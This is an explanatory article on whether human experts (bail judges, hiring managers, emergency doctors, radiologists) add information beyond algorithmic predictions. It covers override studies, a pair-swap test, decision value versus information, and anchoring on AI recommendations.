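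A judge can do worse than the algorithm and still add information, for the reason behind the one-half rule. A second comparison gives better evidence of whether judges do add information. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict the judges' decisions from the information that the original algorithm used. This model captures how judges use the recorded facts, so any difference between its performance and theirs must come from something else. The more skilled judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they knew something relevant that was not in the algorithm's data. The less skilled judges did worse than the model, so whatever else they were considering mostly added noise.

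Some of that noise had identifiable causes. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. In a survey, they also placed more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges placed more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, so override rates couldn't be used to tell them apart. Past performance was more useful, since a judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of the data was on average 0.69 points worse in the second.

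Pressure to follow the algorithm may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Managers who hire against a test

Employers face the same missing outcomes, because they never see how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore the rating. The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the person stayed, because half of hires left within about three months and the firms paid for weeks of training.

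Introducing the test lengthened the average hire's stay by about 25%, even though managers could overrule it. The data from after the test was introduced cover 91,000 hires by 445 managers, who frequently hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

Hoffman and colleagues counted each such pair as an exception and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and a manager hires one of each. The manager has passed over two greens for one yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have meant passing over all three greens twice, for the maximum of six exceptions, so the manager's exception rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

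Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers with one another, which avoids having to guess how rejected applicants would have done. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Where the firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it. That is evidence against the possibility that managers were giving up long stays to get more productive workers, much as the Fed's committee might have been giving up accuracy for something else.

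This method assumes that managers have similar applicants, including in ways the test doesn't measure. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would appear to have made exceptions. The result concerns managers who overrule the test often. A manager's first few exceptions could be well-informed and the rest mistaken, in which case limiting exceptions would work better than banning them.

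### Swapping doctors' decisions

A more direct test of whether people know something extra is to look at cases that the algorithm can't tell apart. Alur and colleagues did this with emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The full test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who have the same nine inputs to the standard risk score, or as nearly the same as possible.
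2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions with no more errors than the doctors really made.

If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine inputs, their real decisions are no better than the swapped ones. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The results depended on how many pairs the test used.

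| Pairs | Pairs with different inputs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 265 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

More pairs give the test more power, but once the identical patients run out, the guarantee against false positives weakens quickly. With 1,000 pairs, the bound on the false-positive rate rises by 63 percentage points if the doctors' chances of having made each decision differ just enough to make a swap 50.1% likely instead of 50%. The actual rate may be far lower than the bound, but the rows with only identical pairs are the safest evidence.

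The test's result also does not depend on how one weighs dangerous discharges against unnecessary admissions. Swapping the decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only when the doctors admitted one and discharged the other, and only one of the two needed care. If the doctors got both right, the swap produces one error of each kind, which is worse however the two are weighed.

The doctors were clearly not trying to be right as often as possible. The rule that beat them on accuracy, which admitted only patients with scores above 7, missed 27% of the patients who needed care. The doctors missed about 1%, because they admitted 86% of all patients. Lowering the rule's cutoff until it also admitted 86% would reduce its accuracy from 79% to about 55%, the same as theirs. So the doctors' accuracy was low mainly because they were cautious. Since the doctors' judgments and the score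 also each contained information the other lacked, combining them should work better than using either alone.

Alur and colleagues also had to deal with missing outcomes. They counted patients as needing care if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. Readmissions reveal many of the mistaken discharges, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure. But a patient at home can't have an urgent hospital procedure. If two identical patients would both have recovered untreated, but one was sent home and the other was admitted and had a procedure anyway, the doctor would get credit in the test for telling them apart. Some of the 42 pairs may be like this, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect the outcome.

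Identical cases are rare when an algorithm uses many inputs, such as every pixel of an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that are effectively identical, in that no model of a chosen type can predict which of them will have the outcome. If the expert's judgement is related to the outcome within such a group, the expert is adding information that those models can't supply.

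The same groups show where to use the expert. Suppose the best available model gives all 100 patients in a group a 30% risk. An expert flags 40 of them, of whom 20 turn out to be ill, and 10 of the other 60 are also ill. Replacing the 30% with 50% for flagged patients and 17% for the rest lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18. In other groups the expert may add nothing, and the model's prediction can be used unchanged. The paper reports that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement improved predictions in some cases that could be identified in advance.

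### Information that doesn't change the decision

An expert can add a lot of information and still not be worth consulting. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) combined an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions with those of five radiologists. For each radiologist, it took the majority view of the other four as the truth. Adding a radiologist's answer to the model's improved the log score by an average of 0.387 nats.

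That is a very large gain, but much of it probably reflects a weak model. When the radiologists reviewed a random half of the cases, accuracy rose by 20 points. Reviewing all of them should therefore add about 40, so the model alone can't have been right much more than 60% of the time. The model's probabilities had also been adjusted only for overall confidence, which can't correct a tendency to predict disease too often. The combined prediction could correct that, so some of the gain may not come from the radiologists. Radiologists who share a misconception will also confirm one another's wrong answers.

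The paper's main point doesn't depend on the exact size of the gain. Suppose an AI estimates a 40% chance of disease, and a radiologist's opinion is equally likely to move that to 20% or 60%. If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, the hospital should treat when the chance is above 50%, so the opinion changes the decision half the time and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. If a missed disease is five times as bad, the hospital should treat when the chance is above about 17%. It will then treat the patient whatever the radiologist thinks, so the opinion has no value for this decision.

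In Shah and colleagues' data, when a false alarm and a missed disease were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's answer tended to improve the decision more in cases where it added more information. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, the result was different for the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most. In 97% of these, the radiologist's answer didn't change the best decision.

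This affects which cases a hospital should send for review. With equal costs and enough time to review 20% of cases, choosing those where the radiologist was most likely to improve the decision raised accuracy by 16 points. Choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information raised it by only 9 points, compared with 8 for choosing at random.

### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

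The radiologists in that study had not seen the model's answers. In practice reviewers often do, and they may then move towards them.

Bail judges respond to algorithmic recommendations. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's risk predictions had not. The judges were therefore not responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported. Angelova and colleagues saw a similar effect in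 their city, where release rates fell by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

These studies show that people depart less from an answer once someone recommends it, but not that they contribute less information. Whether they do depends on which departures they give up. In Angelova and colleagues' study, most judges would have done better with fewer overrides, but the best 10% would have done worse.

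Reviewers who always move halfway towards the AI's answer lose no information if they report probabilities, but they can lose some if they can only answer yes or no. Suppose an AI gives a probability of 80% and a reviewer who hasn't seen it would say 30%. After moving halfway, to 55%, the reviewer answers yes, as the AI did, so their disagreement isn't recorded.

An organisation could measure the effect by randomly assigning reviewers to answer either before or after seeing the AI's answer, then testing how much information each group's answers add to the AI's. Having one group answer both before and after would be a weaker test, because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. If the answers given beforehand add more, the organisation can collect those and combine them with the AI's answers, rather than leaving reviewers to do so.
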